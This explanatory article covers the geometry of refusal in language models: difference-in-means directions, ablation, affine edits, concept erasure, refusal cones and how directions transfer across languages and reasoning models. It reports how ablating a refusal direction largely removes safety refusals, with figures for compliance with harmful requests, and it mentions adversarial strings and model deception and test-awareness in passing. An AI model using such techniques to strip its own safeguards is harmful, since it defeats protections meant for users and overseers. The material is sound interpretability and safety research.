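# How many dimensions refusal, sycophancy, deception and situational awareness occupy in language models

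## What it means for a concept to occupy one dimension or several

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As it processes a text, it turns each token into long lists of numbers that carry information about the text, such as its language, its topic, and whether it contains a harmful request. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of these networks, have found that many concepts appear in these numbers as simple geometric patterns. Often the pattern looks like a single direction, and the further a list of numbers lies along it, the more strongly the concept is present.

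Four concepts have drawn attention because they bear on safety. Refusal is when a model declines a request, usually a harmful one. Sycophancy is when it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. Deception is when it produces falsehoods despite having the information to avoid them. Situational awareness is what a model represents about its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. If such a concept occupies one direction, a developer can detect it and strengthen or weaken it with simple tools built on that direction. If it occupies several, a detector or an edit built on one direction may capture only part of it. Researchers have reported both results, sometimes for the same concept, and some of the conflict arises because they counted different things.

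### Activations, directions and subspaces

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a vector that represents the token alone. Each layer takes this list as input and adds to it in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network, the MLP, transforms what is there. Later layers therefore work on the sum of everything that earlier layers added, which is why the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the residual stream as an additive channel.

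An activation is the content of the residual stream for one token at one layer. It is a list of numbers with a fixed length, which runs to thousands of entries even in small models (2,048 in the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model), so it can be treated as a point in a space of that many dimensions. A direction is an arrow of length one in this space. Multiplying an activation and a direction entry by entry and adding up the products gives how far the activation lies along the direction. Nothing in the residual stream makes the individual entries special, as Barez and colleagues explain, so a concept's direction will usually mix thousands of them.

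Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with many dimensions, most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. Two directions picked at random in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that this weakened some early claims about concept geometry, since even random concepts come out nearly perpendicular. Even a cosine of 0.3 between two concept directions is usually a sign of real overlap.

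Several directions span a subspace, which is the set of all points reachable by adding the directions with any weights, positive or negative. Two directions span a plane. If the weights can't be negative, the reachable points form a cone, which for two directions is a wedge of that plane. This restriction is useful for describing behaviours because a subspace that contains a direction towards refusal also contains the opposite direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) use cones so that every direction inside strengthens refusal.

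### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than today's models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors a small network had learned, the difference between "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman". A 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues put the general claim in its modern form, that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Use of the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" then grew quickly, from 11 new papers in 2023 to 447 in 2025, according to a count by Lee and colleagues.

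In its weak form, the hypothesis is that each concept lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, such as a line or a plane. The strong form adds that this subspace is always a line, so each concept has one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, separated the two forms after finding that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so the finding is evidence against the strong form but is compatible with the weak one.

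The labels "strong" and "weak" can mislead anyone reading across papers. Lee and colleagues, who take their terms from Smith's 2024 post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, call the hypothesis strong if *all* features are directions and weak if *some* are. Their distinction concerns how many features are directions, whereas the question for refusal, sycophancy, deception and situational awareness is whether each occupies a line or a larger subspace.

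In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah traced part of the confusion to his own group's 2022 wording, which conflated the claims that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Linear behaviour means that the vectors of concepts present at the same time add together, and that a concept's vector gets longer but keeps its direction when the concept is more strongly present. Olah thinks linearity matters much more, because most interpretability work could adapt with little change to features with several dimensions, but would be "back to the drawing board" if features did not add and scale in this way.

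The survey by Barez and colleagues lists three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis. First, simple linear detectors work for a wide range of concepts and models. Second, adding a vector to the activations often changes behaviour in the intended way. Third, sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, recover many directions that humans can interpret. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has its own direction and a strength that varies with the input. The survey also lists counterexamples and calls the hypothesis "a useful approximation that holds in some settings".

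How many dimensions a concept appears to occupy depends heavily on how the researcher defines it. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear detectors trying to tell black discs from white ones were only 62 to 75% accurate, which looks like evidence of a nonlinear representation. Relabelling the discs as "mine" and "yours" raised accuracy to 99% on the same model. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, the place in the network, the definition of the concept and the dataset. A claim about how many dimensions refusal or deception occupies needs the same four details.

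### From a contrast set to a direction

Most experiments on these concepts begin with a contrast set, two groups of prompts or responses that differ in the concept. For refusal the positives might be harmful requests and the negatives harmless ones. The simplest way to get a direction out of it is the difference in means:

r = (mean activation on the positives) − (mean activation on the negatives)

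Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this vector in two interventions. Write r̂ for r divided by its own length, so that only the direction is left. Directional ablation removes the part of an activation x that lies along r̂:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Here r̂ᵀx is the distance that x reaches along the direction, and multiplying it by r̂ turns that distance back into a vector, which the formula subtracts. Everything perpendicular to r̂ stays as it was. Steering adds the vector instead:

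x′ = x + αr

The number α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers away from the concept. Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer but steered at only one, with α = 1. They applied both interventions at every token.

Ablation ignores the length of r, while steering depends on it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, object that the literature presents both operations as evidence for "a single direction" although they involve two different mathematical objects. Success with one operation does not guarantee success with the other, so a study that reports only one has tested less than the phrase "a single direction" suggests.

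A linear probe is a detector that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries plus a constant, wᵀx + b. Training sets the weights to best separate the two groups. Researchers often grade the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

A toy example shows what these tools can and cannot detect. Suppose activations have two entries and the model refuses for two kinds of reason, A and B. Type A refusals sit at (2, 1) and type B refusals at (2, −1), in equal numbers, and harmless prompts sit at (0, 0). The mean of all refusals is (2, 0), so the difference in means, the pooled direction, is r = (2, 0). Ablating r sets the first entry to zero.

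| | Activation | After ablating the pooled direction |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of type A | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Refusals of type B | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Mean of all refusals | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Harmless prompts | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The two group means now coincide, but A and B are still as far apart as before. Each type also has its own direction, which runs from the harmless prompts to that type. The cosine between these two directions is (2·2 − 1·1)/5 = 0.6, and the pooled direction lies in the cone between them.

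One more measure is needed, for how evenly a set of vectors spreads over its directions. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix M. The stable rank is their total squared length divided by the squared length along the strongest direction, or in symbols

stable rank = ‖M‖²_F / ‖M‖²₂

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) applies stable rank to refusal activations after subtracting the harmless mean. In the toy case, one refusal of each type gives a total squared length of 5 + 5 = 10, of which 4 + 4 = 8 lies along the first axis, so the stable rank is 10/8 = 1.25. For any two vectors of equal length whose cosine c is not negative, the stable rank is 2/(1 + c), which is 1 if they point the same way and 2 if they are perpendicular.

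### Five ways to count

Asked how many dimensions refusal has in this little model, a researcher could defend several answers.

| What is counted | Definition | Answer in the toy case |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Directions along which the activations spread | 2, or 1.25 by stable rank |
| Detection | Directions a detector must read to recognise the concept | 1 |
| Erasure | Directions one must remove before no linear probe can recover the label | 1 for refusal against harmless; 2 if the labels also separate A from B |
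| Control | Directions one must change to switch the behaviour on and off | Unknown from the activations alone |
| Independence | Directions that act without affecting one another | The type directions fail; the rest is unknown |

Variation is the easiest measure to compute, but it is also the easiest to read too much into. It is usually measured with principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the activations vary along them. In the toy case, the refusals differ from the harmless mean along two directions, but the stable rank is well below 2 because the two types share most of their displacement. If the shared part were larger, with the types at (10, 1) and (10, −1), the stable rank would fall to 1.01, even though A and B would be no closer together. A stable rank near 1 therefore shows that one direction dominates, but not whether a smaller one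 matters. The count also depends on the reference point. Measured from their own mean instead of the harmless one, the refusals vary only along the second axis, so they occupy one dimension, which is perpendicular to the pooled direction.

The scale of each coordinate also matters. Doubling the second coordinate everywhere moves the types to (2, 2) and (2, −2), which lowers their cosine to 0 and raises the stable rank to 2, although a linear detector could undo the change by halving one weight. Yao and colleagues show that, in general, any reversible linear change of coordinates preserves the exact rank but can change cosines and effective ranks. Their objection to these measures is strongest inside attention heads, where one can rescale the coordinates without changing what the model computes. This rescaling does not affect the residual stream, where most studies of refusal take their measurements.

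One direction is enough for detection here, because every refusal scores 2 on the first axis and every harmless prompt scores 0. A detector built from type A alone would also do fairly well, scoring type A at 2.24, type B at 1.34 and harmless prompts at 0. If the types overlapped less, this detector would do worse on type B, and a threshold set for type A could miss type B entirely.

The direction that detects a concept can differ from the one that controls it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that, under the linear representation hypothesis, the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it off can be almost perpendicular. The two come close together only if their lengths are also restricted to near 1. A probe has to cancel out interference from everything else in the activation, and the best weights for that can point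 well away from the concept's own vector.

Which directions control refusal depends on how the later layers use an activation, which the picture of points doesn't show. Three models could have the same activations but refuse under different conditions. The first refuses whenever the first entry exceeds 1, so ablating the pooled direction stops all refusals, and adding r to a harmless prompt causes one. The second refuses whenever the second entry is more than ½ away from zero. Ablating the pooled direction changes nothing in this model, and adding r to a harmless prompt moves it to (2, 0), between the two types, where the model does not refuse. The third refuses on either signal. Adding r is enough to make it refuse, but stopping its refusals requires ablating both axes. All three behave identically on the original prompts, so only an intervention can distinguish them. The third model shows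 why steering dimensionality has to be defined as the smallest number of directions needed both to induce and to suppress a behaviour reliably.

Independence is the most demanding of the five. Removing type A's direction from a refusal of type B leaves 64% of B's squared length, so the two type directions interfere. The pooled direction and the A-minus-B direction are perpendicular and so do not interfere at that layer, but later layers can still mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore call two directions representationally independent only if ablating one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. Engels and colleagues use a statistical criterion instead and call a multidimensional feature irreducible if it cannot be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

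### Why a yes/no label favours the answer "one"

Most contrast sets have two sides, which by itself biases several of these counts towards one. Subtracting one group's average activation from the other's gives a single vector, whatever the shape of the two groups. A linear probe for a yes/no label also uses a single direction, so it gives the same score to two activations that differ only at right angles to that direction. Olah points out that even when a concept does have several dimensions, probing for one property fixed in advance, such as "Tuesday" in a circle of weekdays, will still find a direction for it. A probe can therefore work however many dimensions the underlying concept has.

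*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), a paper on concept erasure, proves that if every class has the same mean activation, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This holds for any convex loss, including those commonly used to train linear probes. With a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all classes share the same mean, the predictor's output there is the same for every class, so it can do no better than a constant. Conversely, if no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, the class means must be equal.

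Hiding a yes/no label from linear probes requires making the mean activations of the two classes equal, and removing the direction between them does this. Directional ablation works because r − r̂r̂ᵀr = 0, where r is the difference between the means and r̂ is the unit vector along it. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) chooses the edit that hides the label while changing the activations least on average, and for a binary label it also removes just one direction. A label with k values needs at most k − 1. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, an older language model, they removed 17 dimensions. This limit comes from the number of values the label has. One direction is therefore enough to hide any binary label from linear probes at one layer, so finding that it is enough for "refusal or not" is not a discovery about the model.

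An older procedure gives far higher dimension counts. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier for the label, removes the direction it used, and repeats this on what is left until no classifier beats always guessing the most common label. After 35 rounds on gender in word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, and they concluded that the gender subspace is spanned by "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions. On the part-of-speech tags, according to Belrose and colleagues, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, and classifiers still did better than guessing the most common tag.

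Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explained where the extra directions come from. They repeated the gender experiments with a single projection along the difference in means, which achieved what iterative projection needed 10 to 15 rounds to do. The classifiers in iterative projection were support vector machines, which maximize the gap between two groups and so depend on the points at the edge of each group, not on where most of the points lie. Removing such a classifier's direction closes the gap but can leave the means apart, so another classifier can still separate the groups. Iterative projection seemed to remove more bias on some measures, but following the single projection with random ones produced the same gains.

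The toy case reproduces the effect if type A is three times as common as type B. A support vector machine that separates refusals from harmless prompts still finds the first axis, because the edges of the groups have not moved. After that axis is removed, the refusals average (0, 0.5) and the harmless prompts (0, 0), so a second classifier can still do better than chance, and iterative projection gives a count of two directions. The difference in means is now (2, 0.5), and removing that one direction makes the averages equal, which gives a count of one. Each count correctly describes its procedure, but neither is the number of dimensions that the model uses for refusal.

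Erasure in the LEACE sense is also weaker than the word suggests. The theorem covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not one. In the earlier example with equal numbers of A and B, suppose half of all prompts are harmless. After the pooled direction is ablated, the rule "call it a refusal if the second entry exceeds ½" still gets 75% of prompts right, including every A and every harmless one, although training with a convex loss would never arrive at this rule. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem doesn't cover AUROC either. In the version with three times as many As, a linear score that points towards type A ranks a random refusal above a random harmless prompt 75% of the time even after the means coincide. The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the edit, and new data may have slightly different means.

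Detection is even easier with a nonlinear detector. In the toy case, it can identify every refusal just by checking whether the second entry is far from zero. Similarly, in the gender experiment of Ravfogel and colleagues, a small nonlinear network recovered gender with 85% accuracy after all 35 rounds.

A concept erased across a whole dataset can also remain detectable within subgroups. After the ablation, an ordinary linear probe can still perfectly separate type A refusals from harmless prompts when only those two groups are compared. Ravfogel et al. had warned that gender can be hidden across a dataset of people from many professions and still be detectable among the nurses. He et al. tested for this effect in four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes from photographs of faces. In all four, an attribute removed with LEACE remained detectable among images that shared the other attribute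 in the pair. They also proved that when two binary labels are correlated, any edit that linearly hides one of them both overall and within each group of the other must also remove every linear trace of that other label. Refusal and the topic of a request are likely to be correlated in most contrast sets, so a refusal label that looks erased on the pooled data may well be detectable within individual topics.

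All of this applies to a single layer. An edit at one layer changes the activations at every later layer, and because those layers are nonlinear, they can turn a leftover difference, such as the one between (0, 1) and (0, −1), back into a difference in means. Belrose and colleagues therefore fitted their edits in sequence, each on activations that the earlier edits had already changed. When they removed part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69. Theorems about linear probes do not determine results like these, or whether a model will still refuse after researchers ablate one refusal direction.

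## The experiment that found a single refusal direction

The debate over refusal's dimensions began with a 2024 experiment by Arditi and colleagues. They first looked for the circuit behind refusal, meaning the individual neurons and attention heads that produce it. They found a rough outline of one but learned little from it, according to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 forum post that previewed their paper. They then tested the simpler hypothesis that many different harmful requests all produce the same intermediate feature, which causes the model to refuse. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals and inserting it should cause them.

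### Choosing one direction from many candidates

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They contrasted 128 harmful instructions, such as a request for a computer virus, with 128 harmless ones, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college.

A chat model's input ends with a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. At these tokens the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer, so a signal to refuse should be present there. Arditi and colleagues computed the difference in means at each of these positions in every layer. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers and five such positions, which gives 160 candidate vectors.

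They tested the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions and chose the one whose ablation most reduced refusal, provided that it met three conditions. Adding it had to make refusal of harmless instructions more likely than not, ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged, and it could not come from the last fifth of the layers. The last condition excludes directions that only represent a word such as "I", which begins many refusals. The layer of the chosen direction ranged from about a quarter of the way through the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to more than three quarters of the way through the largest Qwen model.

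### The two tests

In the first test, the researchers ablated the chosen direction while the models responded to 100 new harmful instructions from ten categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. Refusals fell sharply, and in Llama 3 8B the share of replies scored as refusals went from 95% to 1%. In the second test, the researchers added the vector while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse these too. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not help because yoga can be dangerous.

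Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, because the models largely stopped refusing when it was removed and refused harmless requests when it was added. The tests also rule out that the direction is a mere by-product of reading a harmful request, since removing a by-product would not change the model's behaviour. Further evidence comes from strings of apparently random text that stop a model from refusing. When the researchers appended one to harmful requests, the direction's presence in Qwen 1.8B fell to about the level seen on harmless requests, though they checked only one string in one model.

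To score the replies, they searched for twelve stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and counted any reply that contained one as a refusal. This method can overcount or undercount refusals. With the direction ablated, Qwen 72B sometimes opened with a stock phrase and then gave harmful content anyway, while Llama 3 70B, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round without using a stock phrase. They therefore also used Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, to label each reply as safe or unsafe. Ablation reduced the share of safe replies from Llama 3 8B from 97% to 15%. Only 1% of its replies were still counted as refusals, so a model that no longer refuses does not always give a harmful answer.

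To check whether ablation had simply prevented the models from producing the stock phrases, the researchers asked the ablated Llama 3 8B to repeat a sentence it normally used in refusals, and it did.

Ablating the direction had mostly small side effects. On five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, it lowered scores by less than one percentage point on average, though Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on grade-school mathematics. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to what models refuse. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, whereas the ablated model offered reasons for a cover-up.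 The direction seems to affect some behaviour besides outright refusal.

### What the result establishes

Of the five counts, this finding concerns control. One direction is enough to switch off refusal of plainly harmful requests and to switch on refusal of harmless ones, but this does not show that no other direction can do the same. Suppose that harmless prompts sit at (0, 0), refused prompts sit at (1, 1), and the model refuses whenever an activation is more than 1.2 away from the origin. This rule uses both entries of the activation, yet ablating the difference in means still stops refusal, because it moves the refused prompts to (0, 0), and adding it still causes refusal, because it moves the harmless prompts to (1, 1).

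The first axis also passes. Ablating it leaves the refused prompts at (0, 1), too close to the origin for a refusal, and adding a vector of the same length as before moves the harmless prompts to (1.41, 0), far enough away for one. The second axis and every direction in between pass too. Real models appear to behave similarly, since *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* describes cones of up to five dimensions whose directions all control refusal.

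The selection procedure could not have revealed this, because it returns a single vector however many candidates work. Arditi and colleagues call the paper "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract the direction. The procedure also accepted only candidates that could induce refusal, so the second test partly confirms a property they had selected for. The test isn't circular, though, because the final tests used new instructions. Also, in the earlier forum post, the group had selected directions only for their effect when ablated, and adding those directions still caused refusals.

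The selected vectors also differed in how well they induced refusal. On the selection prompts, adding the vector to Llama 3 8B gave average log-odds of refusal of 7.7, or a probability above 99.9%. For Llama 3 70B, the average was 0.13, or about 53%, which only just met the condition for selection. Both figures are estimated from the first word of the reply, so they don't show how often the larger model would go on to refuse.

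The forum post also reports that the first principal component alone separated harmful from harmless activations, and that from a certain layer onwards it coincided with the difference in means. This does not support a one-dimensional subspace as strongly as the post claims, because when two groups are far enough apart, the first principal component mainly reflects the gap between them. In the earlier toy example, with as many harmless prompts as refusals, the variance is 1 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The first principal component is therefore the difference in means, and it separates the groups perfectly, even though the two types of refusal differ along the second axis.

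Pooling every kind of harm under one label has a similar effect, because averaging over 128 varied instructions keeps what the harms have in common and tends to cancel what is specific to fraud or malware. Ablation worked on nearly all the test instructions in Llama 3 8B, so refusal in that model must depend on something the ten categories share. The categories may still differ in ways the average hides. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that directions for individual types of refusal transferred poorly to other types, while a direction from a mixture worked broadly. Arditi and colleagues' contrast set contained no refusals for reasons other than safety, so their result cannot show whether those refusals share the direction.

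It is also unclear what the direction represents. Because the models generally refused the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, comparing the two sets cannot separate refusal from harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent "harm" or "danger", or might not match any concept with a simple name.

### A baseline as well as a direction

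Ablation sets an activation's position along the refusal direction to zero, which makes sense only if zero corresponds to no refusal. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that it generally doesn't, because typical activations can be far from the origin. Suppose harmless prompts average 5 along the direction and harmful ones average 8. Ablation moves both to 0, which is further from the harmless average than 8 is.

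They propose treating refusal as an affine function of the activation, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. The constant sets the baseline from which the strength of refusal is measured. Their edit first removes an activation's component along the direction, then puts it back at a chosen level:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx + r̂r̂ᵀμ₋ + αr

μ₋ is the mean activation on harmless prompts, and r is the difference in means. The edit sets every activation's component along the direction to the harmless average (5 in the example) when α = 0, and to the harmful average (8) when α = 1. The forum post had already used the α = 1 version to induce refusal. Ordinary steering with α = 1 instead adds 3 to each component, so harmless prompts move from 5 to 8 and harmful ones from 8 to 11.

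Marshall and colleagues tested the edit on ten open models, including Llama 3 70B, and found that it made refusal depend less on the prompt and more on α than steering did. Control was imperfect, and in Llama 3 8B the edit worked best at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, slightly outside the expected range. The difference was clearest in a model based on RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain ablation made this model produce nonsense, but it produced coherent text once the edit restored the harmless baseline.

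The affine proposal still uses a single direction, but it changes how to interpret a failed ablation. If ablating a direction breaks a model, the cause may be that zero was the wrong baseline, so the failure alone is not evidence that refusal has more dimensions. Successful ablation may also depend on where the activations are located. The toy examples avoid the problem by placing harmless prompts at the origin.

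### Transfer across languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a refusal direction found in one language also works in others. If each language had its own direction, a model's refusals would span several dimensions even if one were enough in English. They machine-translated harmful and harmless instructions from English into 13 other languages. Ablating the English direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in every language, in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked almost as widely, generally bringing compliance close to or above 90%. The directions from different languages were also nearly parallel.

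Languages can share a refusal direction and still differ in how reliably the model refuses. Without any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated in other languages than in English, and that the harmful prompts the model complied with lay between the two groups. This suggests that the languages differ mainly in how far harmful prompts shift the model's activations along the direction.

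Yoruba was the only language in the study with few resources for language technology, and adding a refusal direction worked less well in it. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore repeated the experiment in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Before any intervention, the model complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. The English and Belarusian directions transferred to all four languages, though the Belarusian one had little effect in Bashkir. Ablating the Bashkir direction raised compliance in English only from 5% to 6%, and ablating the Tajik direction raised it only to 33%.

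In the one model tested, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer used for the experiment. Ablating the Bashkir direction did not increase compliance even in Bashkir, so the angle is weak evidence for a second refusal dimension. A simpler explanation is that the model answers nearly all harmful and harmless prompts in Bashkir, so the contrast between them contains little information about refusal. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir and English signals aligned better in later layers, so comparing them at a single layer understates what they share.

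### Replications on newer models

Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not extend to larger, proprietary or future models. The newer tests still use fairly small open models. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) covers eight models, including members of the Qwen3.5 family, and uses a direction based on how a change of wording shifts activations. Moving activations against this direction undid 41% to 92% of the extra refusal that inserted text had caused, and moving them along it made the models refuse the original text more often. Larger shifts had a larger effect, while shifts of the same size in random perpendicular directions changed the refusal rate by at most two percentage points.

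The direction may have to be added throughout the reply to cause refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a test on a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A harm direction added at layer 10 during a single pass faded within about two layers, but it produced refusal when the intervention continued as the model generated text.

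This matters especially for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four of them, including Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. They compared harmful and borderline prompts that the model consistently refused with ones it consistently answered. This contrast set separates refusal from harmfulness better than the 2024 set did. Ablating the direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in models without a chain of thought. It also typically lowered reasoning benchmark scores by 5 to 30% of their original value, so the direction was harder to separate from the models' general abilities.

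Whether a model refuses depends partly on the text of its reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues had a distilled eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer the same prompt repeatedly, and found that fixing the chain of thought roughly halved the variation in how fully it complied. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied the same model on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. Steering away from refusal reversed 39% of the refusals when they kept the original reasoning, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. That new reasoning still reversed 48% of the refusals when they turned steering off. Stock phrases had caught only 36% of the refusals in a hand-labelled sample, so they did not rely on them to score the replies.

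Yang and colleagues conclude that a single direction does not fully account for refusal in this model. Their results show that the refusal signal is in both the activations and the written reasoning. The results do not show that the signal has several dimensions within the activations, since steering along one direction reversed nearly all the refusals once the reasoning could change.

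## Refusal cones and independent refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions beyond the one Arditi and colleagues selected in each model. They found cones in which many directions control refusal, and also several directions that act largely independently of one another.

### Training a direction

Researchers compute the difference in means from activations alone and test its effects afterwards. Wollschläger and colleagues instead start with a random direction and improve it by gradient descent, making many small changes to lower a numerical penalty called the loss. The model's weights stay fixed. The loss has three parts, one for each property a refusal direction should have. Ablating the direction should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave responses to harmless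 requests unchanged.

They trained directions in this way for seven chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The trained directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means and had smaller side effects. On TruthfulQA, where Arditi and colleagues had seen scores fall in every model, ablating the difference in means lowered scores by 5.6 percentage points on average, while ablating the trained direction lowered them by 3.1. The difference in means therefore captures something that isn't needed to control refusal.

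A direction can push a model into refusing even if the model's ordinary refusals don't depend much on it. When Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction in Llama 3 8B only to induce refusal, ablating it stopped far fewer refusals than ablating one trained both to induce and to suppress refusal.

### From one direction to a cone

To find a cone, they trained a basis for it, a set of perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N whose non-negative combinations make up the cone. At each training step, they computed the three-part loss for the basis vectors and for random directions drawn from the cone. They adjusted the basis to lower the loss, then made its vectors perpendicular again, which keeps them from collapsing onto a single direction. The loss includes the basis vectors separately because they form the edges of the cone, where the effect tends to weaken first.

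Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all three model families. As the number of dimensions grew, however, the least effective directions in the sample became weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, they were so weak at five dimensions that the group thinks this model probably supports only four. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the decline was faster in smaller models. One possible reason is that larger models have wider residual streams (5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,536 in the smallest), which leaves room for more perpendicular directions that control refusal.

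Inducing refusal was easier than suppressing it. Most directions in the Qwen cones made the models refuse harmless requests, even when the cones had many dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes a similar asymmetry, in which adding different refusal directions has similar effects but ablation reveals several components.

The directions in a cone may also affect different prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled a few directions from the cone and kept the one that worked best on each prompt. This suppressed refusal more than using a single direction, randomly sampling the same number of replies, and keeping the best reply. The advantage disappeared as the number of samples grew, so the directions differ only modestly in which prompts they affect.

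The number of dimensions found also depends on how well the search works. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, applied the same method to yes/no answers about simple facts. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, directions from a five-dimensional cone flipped at least 97% of the answers. In Gemma 2 2B, the share fell from 100% in two dimensions to 27% in five. In Qwen 2.5 3B, it rose from 45% in two dimensions to 79% in four. A four-dimensional cone contains many two-dimensional ones, so the search almost certainly missed a better two-dimensional cone.

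### Whether a single direction could explain the cone

Many perpendicular directions can control refusal even if the model uses only one. Suppose that refusal depends on a single direction t at the centre of a five-dimensional cone:

t = (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ + b₅)/√5

Each basis vector then has a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with t. If an activation's refusal signal lies along t, ablating a direction whose cosine similarity with t is c leaves a fraction 1 − c² of that signal. Ablating one basis vector therefore leaves 80% of the signal at that layer.

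Most of the cone lies closer to t than its edges do. The last column of the table gives the average for directions drawn evenly from the cone.

| Dimensions of the cone | Cosine of a basis vector with t | Signal left after ablating a basis vector | Signal left after ablating a random direction from the cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 50% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 67% | 24% |
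| 4 | 0.50 | 75% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 80% | 29% |

If refusal has a single underlying direction t, typical samples from a cone should keep working as the cone's dimension grows, while the worst samples weaken. Wollschläger and colleagues found this pattern. The steering results are also consistent with a single direction. Adding a basis vector of a five-dimensional cone moves an activation 45% as far along t as adding a vector of the same length along t. That may be enough to induce refusal in a model such as Llama 3 8B, where adding the full difference in means does so by a wide margin.

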